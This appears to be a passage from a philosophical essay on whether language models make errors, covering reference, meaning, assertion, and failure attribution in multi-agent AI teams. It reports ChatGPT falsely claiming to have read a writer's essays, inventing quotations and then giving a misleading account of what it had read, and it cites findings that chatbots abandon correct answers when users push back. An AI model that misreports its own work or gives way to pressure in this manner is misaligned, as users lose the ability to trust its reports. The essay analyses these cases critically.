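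The reviewers did not always agree either. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and gave different labels to 56 of them, which a third review settled. In 53 of the 56, one reviewer had blamed the question or the key and the other had not. This is partly because faulty questions were so common, and partly because judging whether a question is ambiguous is harder than checking a calculation, since it depends on what a physicist can be expected to assume. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 of the 56 cases.

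### Labels for offence and tone

Some labels can't be checked by calculation. Suppose five annotators, people paid to label examples for training or testing AI systems, read a joke and three call it offensive. A system that labels the joke harmless disagrees with the recorded label, but whether it has made a mistake depends on what the label means.

It might mean that most people in some population would find the joke offensive. This is a judgment about a community, so the community's reactions are the standard, as in Blackburn's exception. The five annotators are only a sample, however. If 60% of the population would call the joke offensive, the chance that at least three of five people picked at random would do so is

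10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Nearly a third of such panels would record the opposite label, and two panels would disagree about 43% of the time. A system that disagrees with one panel may therefore be right about the population. For a joke like this, "60% would find it offensive" is a better answer than either label.

Even the whole population could be wrong about its own reactions. Most people might be privately offended by the joke but laugh politely, so each assumes the others enjoyed it. If asked whether most people find it offensive, they would all say no and be wrong. The correct answer depends on how people react, and their beliefs about each other's reactions can be false.

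The label might instead mean that the joke deserves to cause offence. In that case, a person can think their whole society is wrong, just as Horton's former Christian thinks a whole religion is. Roth notes that in America the word "boy" went from innocuous to racially charged in some uses. Someone could say that the word changed, so earlier speakers made no mistake, or that it had always been insulting and they had failed to notice. Adding more annotators would not settle which description is right. People have to argue about it, and they disagree about what would settle the argument.

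Speakers can partly check how others judge their tone. Roth points out that "That's nice" can be sincere or disdainful. Someone who meant it sincerely can correct a listener who heard a sneer. But the speaker's intention doesn't settle what the tone was, because people can sound rude without meaning to. If the speaker, the listeners and the annotators all disagree, there may be no further fact about the tone that any of them missed.

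### Which questions a group can get wrong

A proof or a measurement can show that any number of people are wrong. Ansari and colleagues mention several long-standing mathematical conjectures that AI systems have recently helped to settle, including the Jacobian conjecture, which has a counterexample. The conjecture says that certain systems of polynomials can always be reversed by other polynomials. The counterexample would have refuted it even if every mathematician had believed it, and anyone who doubted the counterexample could work through the algebra. Other questions leave less room for a group to be wrong.

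| Question | Could everyone be wrong? | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| What is 19 + 19, if "+" means addition? | Yes | Counting or a proof |
| What is the energy of this system, given a convention for spin? | Yes | A calculation or a measurement |
| Which convention should a field adopt? | Only in the sense of choosing an inconvenient one | Trouble in using it |
| Is this note in harmony with the rest of Blackburn's orchestra? | Not about which chord to play | Nothing beyond the other players |
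| Do most people find this joke offensive? | In what they believe about each other, but not in how they react | Asking people privately |
| Does this joke deserve to cause offence? | Probably, though philosophers dispute it | Moral argument, with no agreed test |

A lone pupil or AI system that disagrees with everyone else on either of the first two questions may have found a mistake, and the others can check. But a player in Blackburn's orchestra who insists on D major while the rest play C major has not found a mistake, although the others could decide to switch to D major.

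## Whether language models are bound by human standards

A pupil who disagrees with the whole class about a sum can be right only if they all mean the same thing by the plus sign. One natural explanation of this shared meaning is that people defer to those they learned their words from. They use a word to mean whatever those people mean by it, even when they do not fully know what that is. Tyler Burge gave the best-known example in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979).

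Burge imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that he has it in his wrists and ankles. When his thigh starts to ache, he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

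Burge then changed only the community. Suppose the patient has the same body, the same sensations and the same history of hearing and making sounds, but the people around him also use "arthritis" for certain other ailments, including the one in his thigh. When he tells his doctor that he has arthritis there, he makes no mistake. Nothing inside the patient differs between the two stories, so Burge concluded that what the patient believes depends partly on how other people use the word.

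This makes the content of an error social, but it does not show that every error is social. Burge compared two people who both live among others, and the community in each story settles only which ailments count as arthritis, not where the ache is. His argument does not rule out that someone who had always lived alone might have her own word for sore joints and mistake a pulled muscle for one. An individualist could even argue that the patient was wrong by his own standard too under Blackburn's condition, because he withdraws his answer after asking a doctor, which is one of his own ways of checking.

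The patient's willingness to be corrected also affects whether we say he is wrong. If he had insisted that "arthritis" was simply his name for this kind of ache, it would be more natural to say that he used the word in his own way than that he had a false belief about arthritis. To apply Burge's reasoning to a language model, we need to find something equivalent to the patient's deference.

### False outputs, errors and answerability

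The patient's sentence is false. He has also made a mistake, and his doctor is entitled to ask him to defend what he said or take it back. We rarely separate these claims when we talk about people, but for a language model, one can be true without the other.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it called one "stunning". When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written.

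For the reply to be false, its words need only have their ordinary meaning. ChatGPT has made an error only if some standard also binds it, and it is answerable only if it owes Guinzburg a reason or a correction. For example, a program that writes the wrong options for a multiple-choice test can produce falsehoods without making an error, and someone who does sums in private can make errors that nobody is entitled to complain about.

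### Whether a model's words refer to anything

A sentence about Madrid can be false only if "Madrid" refers to Madrid. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke described how this works for people. Someone names a thing, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. A new speaker joins the chain by intending to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears about Napoleon and decides to use the name for a pet aardvark has not joined the chain.

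People on the chain can be badly misinformed and still refer to the right person. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was in fact proved by Kurt Gödel. If "Peano" meant whoever fits Lucy's information, her sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would be about Gödel and would be true. Because she is on the chain, it is about Peano and is false. If models can join such chains, a model that prints the same sentence has also printed a falsehood about Peano, however little information it has about him.

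Koch (2025) argued in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that language models can use names to refer. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, so they cannot join a chain in the way that Lucy did. But in Koch's view, the intention serves to keep later uses of the name continuous with earlier ones. People need an intention for this because they are free to use the name for something else, as the aardvark's owner did. Developers build a model to use words as its training texts use them, so its design secures the same continuity.

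Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubted the claim that models use words the way people do, since models represent words by their statistical distribution and cannot see a beach ball to describe it as red. Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim concerns what developers build models to do, not how models do it, and that people can refer to things they could never identify by sight. This seems right, since Lucy could refer to Peano without being able to recognize him.

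Green's objection about scope is harder to dismiss. Koch's account covers names and words for kinds, but not words like "no" and "might", which nobody introduced by naming something. "No even number is prime" is false because 2 is both even and prime, but this depends on what "no" means as much as on what "prime" means.

Green's alternative starts from a distinction drawn by J. L. Austin. Someone performs a phatic act by uttering words of a language with sensitivity to their grammar. They perform a locutionary act if they also know what the words mean, and an illocutionary act if they commit themselves to what they have said, for example by asserting it. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. The words still mean that the dog barks, so Green has said something true or false without knowing what. Dust that happened to settle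 in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Grammar plays a large part in producing models' output, so Green concludes that models perform at least phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning.

Koch objects that even a phatic act requires an intention. A cough that sounds like "go" is not the word "go", because the person did not mean to say a word. If models have no intentions, their outputs would not be words either. But Koch has already accepted that a model's design can take the place of an intention in the case of names. Green could say the same about whole sentences, since developers design models to produce English and nobody designs a cough to do so.

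Another of Koch's objections is more damaging. Suppose Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happens to have it. Koch has not referred to that person, even though the grammar was correct. Green can reply that correct grammar shows only that someone is using the language, and that the language's conventions connect names with their bearers. But for names, those conventions look much like Koch's chains, so the two accounts may depend on each other.

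*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* relies on designers' intentions instead. It argues that models cannot join Kripke's chains because training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. It partly supports this with ChatGPT's own answers about how it works, which are weak evidence, but its positive proposal does not depend on them. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a truth without having intentions, because its makers designed it to state the temperature. Similarly, developers designed ChatGPT to give true answers to questions, so its answers can be true or false.

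On all three accounts, ChatGPT's reply to Guinzburg was false. Koch's and Green's arguments don't show that ChatGPT erred, because a sentence can have its usual meaning even if nothing binds the speaker to the truth. Green notes that an actor on stage can say that a dog barks without being committed to it. The design account does imply that ChatGPT erred, since a false answer is a failure to do what its makers built it to do, like a reading of 70.3 in a freezing room. It therefore shares the difficulties of other accounts based on functions, including how to determine exactly what the makers built the system for.

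### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's output contains nothing that could be false. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions, and that models lack such intentions.

In their best example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, even though her words are true on another reading, the one her listeners would naturally choose. So Sita's intention helps determine which kind of bat her sentence was about.

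They extend the point to every word. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety they are speaking. The intention need not be conscious. Having concepts that correspond to the words, and a thought made up of those concepts that explains the utterance, is enough.

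Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models do not qualify because they learn only how fragments of text follow one another, and the letters of "bat" receive the same numerical code whether the topic is caves or cricket. The code is the same when it enters the network, but later layers adjust it according to the surrounding words, so the model's internal states for "bat" differ between the two topics. If those states explain what the model prints next, they come fairly close to what the argument requires of Sita. The argument works better for an ambiguous sentence without context, where the model may contain nothing that favours one reading over the other.

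Mandelkern and Linzen suggested that to use a word with a community's meaning, a speaker needs only to have acquired it by interacting with that community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the speaker must also intend to defer to the community. Someone who names an aardvark "Napoleon" got the name from a community but does not use it for the emperor. They accept that deference can sometimes settle a meaning. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing which kind of bat is meant, the original speaker's intention decides what she has reported. But they think such cases are rare and that speakers usually need their own intentions to choose between readings. This is a good objection to the idea that contact with a community is enough, but it is weaker against Koch, who agrees that something has to secure continuity and thinks a model's design can do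 so.

If outputs are meaningless, ChatGPT's reply to Guinzburg was, strictly speaking, neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still call it false on its most natural interpretation, and they accept that people can use outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. Anyone testing the model would then be grading an interpretation of its output, and whoever believed that false interpretation would be the one making the error.

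Stone and Stojnić think that the ordinary description is correct. When people complain that a chatbot has "hallucinated" a quotation, they compare what the output means with what the source contains. Stone and Stojnić hold that words can have meaning without a mind or intentions behind them, and that people's own words can also depart from what they had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that people are complaining about the natural interpretation of the output, so the complaint does not refute their view. The dispute makes little difference to whether an answer is marked wrong, because both sides would compare the same sentence with the same facts. It matters more to whether the model erred, because if "28" means nothing when a model prints it, the model cannot have got a sum wrong by printing it.

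### Following a rule or matching a pattern

Even if a model's words have their usual meaning, the model may only be matching how people use them. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, examine this possibility using Paul Horwich's theory that a word gets its meaning from regularities in when people accept sentences containing it. They distinguish explicit rule-following, in which a system knows the rule and applies it, from implicit rule-following, in which it follows the rule without knowing that it does. A system that merely behaves as if it followed a rule, as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity, does neither. Most human speech is implicit rule-following at best. A chatbot seems to meet Horwich's main condition for implicit rule-following, since it uses most words almost exactly as its community does.

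Horwich also considered whether rule-followers must be able to correct themselves by acting against their first inclinations, though he doubted that this was necessary. Janović and Babič think models do badly at such self-correction because they revise an answer only when a user prompts them to. Reasoning models, however, now recheck their answers unprompted, although Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that this rarely changed the answers. By this condition, models are poor rule-followers to varying degrees, but nothing in principle prevents them from improving.

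Matching a community's use of a word is also different from deferring to the community. Deference in Burge's sense requires a tendency to give way to people who know better and to hold firm against people who do not. If most patients believed that arthritis could spread to the thigh, Burge's patient would still accept his doctor's correction, while a model that reproduced the most common use would repeat their mistake. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that chatbots frequently abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. This is not deference either, just as a patient who changed his mind about arthritis whenever a stranger disagreed would not be deferring to medicine.

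Training on human feedback may tie language models to human standards more directly, since people's judgments of better and worse replies shape the model's later behavior. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, use this normative side of training to support a consensus theory of truth for language models. But consensus is a poor standard for most questions of fact. If the people giving feedback all wrongly believed that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, the theory would seem to make this true for the model.

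Wilfrid Sellars's account of learning, which Janović and Babič also discuss, gives a better reason to think that feedback could bind models to human standards. On this account, a child first learns through reinforcement to behave as a rule requires, and only later treats the rule as a norm and uses it to criticise people. Feedback training resembles the first stage, with the raters as teachers, but it is much less clear that models reach the second.

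Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, agrees with the article named in its title that language models are not bound by human standards. Following Brandom, Sambrotta argues that a teacher who corrects a child treats the child as having made a commitment, which the child must defend or give up, whereas developers who train a model only make some sequences of words more likely than others. The model therefore learns which words usually follow which, a different kind of norm from those that govern what follows from a claim or what would justify it.

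The contrast is real, but it does not settle what a trained model can do. A toddler whose parents reward "please" with biscuits may still come to understand politeness. Training works by adjusting probabilities, but this does not show that the trained model responds only to probabilities. Learning changes the strength of connections in a child's brain, and it does not follow that the child responds only to the strength of those connections.

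### Deviant concepts in mathematical proofs

A model that has matched its community's practice so far might still depart from it later. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply Kripke's puzzle to AI-written proofs. A model trained on finitely many examples may have learned a pattern that mathematicians would not recognise. For instance, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5.

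People also learn from finitely many examples, so the same argument might seem to undermine trust in mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such deviance to be rare and easy to correct. They compare models to an alien intelligence whose mistakes can appear anywhere. They argue that human checking doesn't help much, because people are bad at watching for rare errors in text that always sounds authoritative. Having a model translate its proof into a formal language for a computer to check can also fail, since the model might translate it wrongly.

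Models now produce computer-checked proofs of major results. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem they intended, Lean checks every step. A step that relied on 2 + 2 being 5 would fail on line 1,389 as on any other, whatever concept the model had. Tanswell and Berg's worry still applies to an informal proof that nobody has checked against the formal one.

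Both the worry and this answer to it concern outputs, since Tanswell and Berg assume that models do not follow rules and ask only whether what models print accords with mathematicians' concepts. If a model really had the deviant concept, its line would be false as mathematicians read it, but showing that the model had made a mistake would take a further argument. Self-correction can supply that argument. A system that writes formal proofs can submit an attempt to the checker, read the error messages and try again until the proof passes. It then defers to the checker much as Burge's patient defers to his doctor. Mathematicians would accept the proof it keeps, so the attempts it gave up were wrong by its own standard as well as by theirs.

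### Assertion and sanctions

A mathematician who publishes a false proof also has to answer for it. Sambrotta argues that asserting something means taking on this kind of commitment, and that models only simulate doing so. Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT illustrates the claim. When she challenged it about the quotations, it told her that she was right to be frustrated and that it owed her an honest response. It then explained that it could usually read articles on Medium but had been unable to open her essay on another website. The reply sounded like someone taking responsibility, but ChatGPT had not read the Medium articles either.

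Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models cannot, "for now", perform speech acts. On this view, using language normally means acting, and models cannot act because they lack the intentions of an autonomous organism. The argument would apply no matter how much human feedback a model had received.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn proposed less demanding conditions in *AI Assertion*. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They thought that training for accuracy might satisfy the first condition, but that the language models they considered failed the second. Sambrotta accepts both conditions as relevant but holds that the system must also respond to the norms of reasoning as norms.

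It is unclear what would count as sanctioning a model. Guinzburg could stop using ChatGPT, and her complaint might influence the training of its successor, but neither would affect the system that answered her the way losing a reputation affects a careless colleague. Developers can change a model that produces falsehoods, though this seems closer to repairing it than to holding it to account. A model would come closer to meeting the condition if it kept its record between conversations, lost permissions when it proved unreliable, and adjusted what it said accordingly.

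Sambrotta's additional requirement is harder to assess. Sambrotta would say that a chatbot is answerable for what it prints only if it recognises the commitment itself. Brandom's account might seem to require only that users treat the chatbot as committed, since it makes commitments depend on speakers keeping score of one another. Chatbots already give reasons, respond to challenges and withdraw claims, but Sambrotta holds that no such behaviour is sufficient evidence of understanding. If so, unless researchers can say what other evidence would count, a model could improve indefinitely without giving anyone a reason to change their mind about whether it understands.

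Perhaps a chatbot makes assertions on somebody else's behalf, as a spokesperson does. Sambrotta objects that usually nobody vouches for what it prints. That is true of individual sentences, but a company that offers a chatbot to answer customers' questions has plausibly vouched for its answers in general, much as a publisher vouches for an encyclopedia that no one there has read in full. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne have suggested that models are at an intermediate stage, like children who are only beginning to make assertions. Sambrotta rejects this too, arguing that models respond to statistical norms and do not even partly grasp the norms of assertion. The strength of this reply depends on the earlier argument about training.

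Even if models assert nothing, they may still make errors. A castaway who adds wrongly and cuts too few pegs for her holes has made an error without asserting anything. Sambrotta's broader claim, that models do not follow norms of reasoning at all, would count against saying that they err in their reasoning, but the argument about assertion does not establish it. A company can also be answerable for its chatbot's false answer even if the chatbot has made no error. If the company has vouched for the chatbot's answers, a customer who receives a false one can hold the company responsible.

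## Whether a failure belongs to one agent or to the group

A chatbot that gives a customer a false answer may consist of one program that looks up the company's policy, another that writes the reply and a third that checks it. People might agree that the answer is false but disagree about which program, if any, made the mistake. A similar problem arises when people investigate something together, and philosophers of science have proved exact results about it.

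### Methods that work alone but fail in a group

According to the independence thesis, rational individuals can form irrational groups, and rational groups can have irrational members. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks examined several versions of it in *The Independence Thesis* (2011) using the bandit problem, in which learners repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. Each learner sees its own results and those of its neighbours in a network. A method succeeds if the learner's chance of choosing a best option approaches one over time, whichever option is best.

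They assumed that no finite series of results can show for certain which option is best, and proved the following:

- Some methods succeed for a learner working alone but can fail when every member of a group uses them. This result also assumes that every option sometimes pays nothing and sometimes pays something.
- Some collections of methods succeed in any connected group that uses all of them and no others, even though none of the methods succeeds alone.
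- If each method in a collection succeeds whoever its user's neighbours are, then a connected group using the collection also succeeds, whatever larger network surrounds it. But a group can be this robust even if none of its members' methods is.

Suppose drug A cures 40% of patients and drug B cures 60%, but the doctors do not know this. In each round, a doctor treats one patient. She gives the drug with the better record so far, except that in round n she tries the other one with probability 1/nᵏ, where k is the number of doctors whose results she sees, including herself.

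If she works alone, k is 1. Say that A cured her first patient and B failed to cure her second. The chance that she gives only A from round 3 to round N is

(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/4) … (1 − 1/N) = 2/N.

This shrinks towards zero, so she is certain to try B again eventually. She keeps returning to both drugs, and in the long run she learns from their records that B is better.

Now suppose that two doctors use this method and share their results. In the first round, one of them cures a patient with A and the other fails to cure a patient with B. From then on, each tries B with probability 1/n², and the chance that neither ever gives it again is

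[(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²)(1 − 1/4²) …]² = (1/2)² = 1/4.

A single failure can make both doctors permanently abandon the better drug. Under this method, doctors experiment less when they have more colleagues. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to experimenting less as evidence accumulates, which is not unreasonable in itself.

In the opposite case, each doctor has a favourite drug. One gives A whenever no other drug has a better record. Otherwise, in round n, she gives A with probability 1/n and the best drug so far the rest of the time. Alone, she never gives B, because A starts level with it and A's record cannot fall below zero. A doctor who favours B in the same way would stay with B even if A were better. If they work together, however, each sees the other's results and so learns about both drugs. If B had the better record for nearly all of 1,000 rounds, A's supporter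 would still give A about six or seven times. Trials this rare are still enough, in the long run, to correct a misleading start.

These results show what could happen, not how often real groups work like this. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about supposed real cases of rational groups with irrational members. One well-known example is the information cascade, in which people follow those who chose before them, but Rich and Liu argue that it makes more sense as a form of cooperation.

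### Whether the stubborn member is wrong

In round 500, A's supporter gives drug A to a patient even though B has the better record. She chose badly if the standard is this patient's recovery, because the patient would have had a better chance with B. But if the standard is finding out which drug is better, her occasional use of A is part of a method that works.

A learner who persists with A need not believe anything false. The model describes what learners do but not what they believe, so she could expect B to do better and still think that A deserves another trial. If she does believe that A is better, her belief is false, no matter how much her colleagues gain from her persistence.

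It is harder to say whether her method is at fault. It would fail if she worked alone, but it succeeds when she works alongside a colleague who favours B. Its success therefore depends on other people, but this does not support the community thesis, because the colleague's results help her find the better drug while his opinion does not make it better. An individualist can therefore accept the independence thesis and still hold that she sets her own standard, here finding the drug that cures more people.

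The theorems also don't justify unlimited stubbornness. Someone who gives A every time, whatever the evidence, never comes to prefer B, and enough people like that can mislead others too. Some learners choose each option in proportion to the total payoff they have seen from it. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues showed that these learners succeed alone when payoffs are always positive and bounded, but can fail if many of their neighbours always choose the same inferior option.

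### Dekker on human error

Accident investigators also have to decide whether to blame an individual. *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (Dekker, 2007) argued that the errors investigators count are partly a product of how they classify events. The title comes from a deliberately ridiculous calculation in which estimated deaths from medical error per American doctor are about 7,500 times higher than accidental gun deaths per gun owner.

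Dekker's main evidence is a study by Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti, who had pairs of psychologists and air traffic controllers watch other controllers at work and record their errors. All the observers had the same training in the method, but the two professions recorded different numbers and kinds of errors, and very few errors appeared on both lists. The psychologists tended to attribute errors to mental causes such as lapses of attention, while the observing controllers pointed to equipment, staffing and time. The controllers being watched said many of the supposed errors were deliberate strategies for handling problems the observers had not seen. Dekker concluded that there is "nothing inherently 'true' about the error at all".

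The study does show that observers can misjudge what somebody is doing. Marking a controller's deliberate strategy as a lapse is like grading a division problem as if it were addition. This is a reason to find out what the controller was doing, but the controller may still have done it badly.

Some acts also fail on any reasonable classification. In one of Dekker's own examples, a pilot enters the wrong altitude in the flight computer. Observers could record this as a failure to follow procedure or as a lack of skill, but in both cases they would be assuming that the altitude was wrong. If air traffic control cleared the aircraft to 31,000 feet and the pilot, meaning to enter that, typed 13,000, the entry matched neither the instruction nor the pilot's own intention. Investigators can choose whether to emphasise the pilot's typing or a display that made the slip easy to miss, but the entry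 is wrong either way.

Dekker also needs some standard of error, because he says that people's strategies for keeping complex systems safe can be "weak and mistaken" and their confidence misplaced. He recommends studying how people keep these systems safe instead of counting errors. His argument works better against using error counts to measure safety than against the existence of errors.

### Locating failures in teams of AI agents

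Developers of AI systems now face the same problem. They often divide a task among several language-model agents, which plan, search the web, write programs and check one another's work. When the team fails, the developers have to work out from a long log what to repair.

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted such failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Three people who independently labelled 15 logs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But labelling a problem does not show that it caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that Cemri's group found checking failures were also common in runs that succeeded.

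Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released the Who&When dataset in 2025. Human labellers marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of its 184 failed runs. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best language model judge identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

Part of the difficulty was missing information, since the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had been given. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete records. Before discussing uncertain cases, their experts scored 0.72 for agreement on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. An AI judge that could search the full records and was given the correct answer to the task named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description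 of the system, its accuracy on steps fell to 17%. The best models of late 2026 are newer than the ones tested and may do better.

Other researchers doubt that there is always a single right step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might fault an agent for writing a program before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to start.

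These figures give Dekker some support, because what counted as a failure depended on what each expert expected of a good run. But some of the disagreement probably arose because experts missed things. Each worked alone, the longer runs averaged 33 steps, and nobody asked them to reconsider after seeing one another's answers. All three also marked some of the same steps, as we should expect if some acts are failures on any reasonable view of the task.

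In and colleagues then scored language models on how well they ranked steps by the number of experts who had marked them. The models did far better than random guessing. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, while random guessing scored 0.13. This suggests that requiring one correct answer had made earlier models look worse than they were, although a ranking score and the 14% accuracy on Who&When measure different things.

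### The counterfactual test

Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. If F is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, the test looks for the earliest step t such that

F(actual run) = 1 and F(run with step t corrected) = 0.

Suppose a user asks a team for the cost of 40 crates, which the supplier sells for €12 each, so the correct answer is €480. The researcher misreads the price as €21. The coder correctly multiplies 40 by 21, and the checker, who is supposed to compare every figure with its source, approves the answer of €840.

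If the researcher had read the price correctly, the team would have got €480. The coder had nothing to correct. If the checker had done its job, it would have sent the price back and the team would also have got €480. Either correction would therefore have fixed the result, and the test picks the researcher's because it came first.

Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, failure is not inevitable until that agent misses it. The labellers of another dataset, LongRCA, would blame the researcher. According to *CoLFA* (2026), they choose the earliest error that led to the failure and that nobody corrected. If one agent passes a faulty instruction to another, they blame the instruction, but if the recipient departs from a sound instruction, they blame the recipient.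 So if the researcher had reported €12 and the coder had typed 21, they would blame the coder. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, notes that the field has no single definition of what attribution should identify.

The test also requires a separate standard for what counts as an error. If the coder had accidentally typed 12 instead of 21, the team would have reached the right answer, but nobody would call that slip a correction. We have to know what each agent was supposed to do before we can ask whether doing it would have changed the outcome.

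### Running the corrected version

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should actually run the corrected version of a failed run, rather than imagine how it would have gone, as labellers usually do. Researchers would restore the system to the relevant moment, change only what they think caused the failure, and let the agent continue.

Restoring the system exactly is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points, using a fixed program instead of a language model to choose the actions. When tools failed at random 20% of the time, runs from the restored copies differed from the original continuation at 20 of the 24 points, even though the copies always agreed with one another. The saved files omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that too removed every difference. The final grades were the same throughout,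 so comparing only the grades would not have revealed the problem.

Language models also make random choices, so repeating a step can change the outcome without any correction. Shah uses this by having the agent take a step again many times, letting the run continue, and measuring how often it still fails. Suppose the researcher misreads a price one time in ten, the coder never slips, and the checker catches three wrong prices in ten and always passes correct ones. In the failed run, repeating the checker's step produces the right answer 30% of the time. Repeating the coder's step also gives 30%, though the coder did nothing wrong, because the checker then gets another try. Repeating the researcher's step gives

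0.9 + (0.1 × 0.3) = 93%.

To avoid blaming agents like the coder, Shah selects the latest step that clearly changes the outcome when repeated, which here is the checker's. This identifies the last good chance to prevent the failure, but the researcher's step made a much larger difference. If the checker never caught any errors, repeating its step would change nothing, so the rule would blame the researcher instead and excuse the checker because it was ineffective.

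*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by creating failures on purpose. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserts one error, a method that produced 12,326 failures with known origins. This is a good test of whether a judge can find one cause, but we learn less from it about failures with several causes.

### Two faults, each sufficient

Suppose the researcher again misreads €12 as €21, but this time the coder also mistypes 40 as 14. The checker's only job is to confirm that the answer is in euros, and it does so correctly. The team reports €294.

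Correcting the researcher alone gives 14 × 12 = €168, and correcting the coder alone gives 40 × 21 = €840. Both answers are still wrong, so no single correction would have prevented the failure, and by the counterfactual test no agent is to blame. Yet both agents made mistakes, since the researcher's figure does not match the supplier's page and the coder's does not match the order. Philosophers call such a failure overdetermined, because either mistake was enough to cause it and so neither was necessary.

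One response is to divide the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the faults one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the failure. If the researcher's fault comes first, it causes the whole failure and the coder's adds nothing. In the other order, the coder's fault causes all of it. The researcher's share is therefore

½(1) + ½(0) = ½,

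and so is the coder's. In the earlier example, where the team failed only because the researcher misread the price *and* the checker missed it, the first fault adds nothing and the second causes the whole failure, whichever comes first. Each share is again a half. Shah tested the method on a simulated case of this second kind and recovered shares of 0.44 and 0.45. But a developer needs to know which kind of case it is, because repairing either agent would have been enough in one and useless in the other.

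*CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which studies losses by financial agents, therefore also looks for the smallest set of repairs that would remove the loss. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed another measure, an agent's degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the agent's action made the difference. When the researcher and the coder both err, we have to correct one before correcting the other helps, so m is 1 and each is responsible to degree ½. When the checker misses the researcher's mistake, m is 0 for each of them and both are fully responsible.

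| Rule | Researcher misreads the price and checker misses it | Researcher and coder make separate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest single correction that rescues the run | Researcher | Nobody |
| Earliest point at which failure is inevitable | Checker | Researcher |
| Shapley value | Half each | Half each |
| Smallest set of repairs | Either one | Both |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | ½ each |

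The last two rules are the most informative because they distinguish the cases and still count everyone who erred. None of the rules accounts for who *ought* to have caught the mistake. *AUDITA* (2026) adds this by recording each agent's duties in advance and combining them with Chockler and Halpern's measure. In its experiments with teams solving school mathematics problems, an agent with a duty to check the combined answer shared responsibility for nearly every failure, but the single-culprit labels listed only the agent that made the original mistake. AUDITA's method had the lowest average error, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model judge. However, the correct answers in this comparison came from a duty-based version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, so AUDITA's method, built on the same idea, had an advantage.

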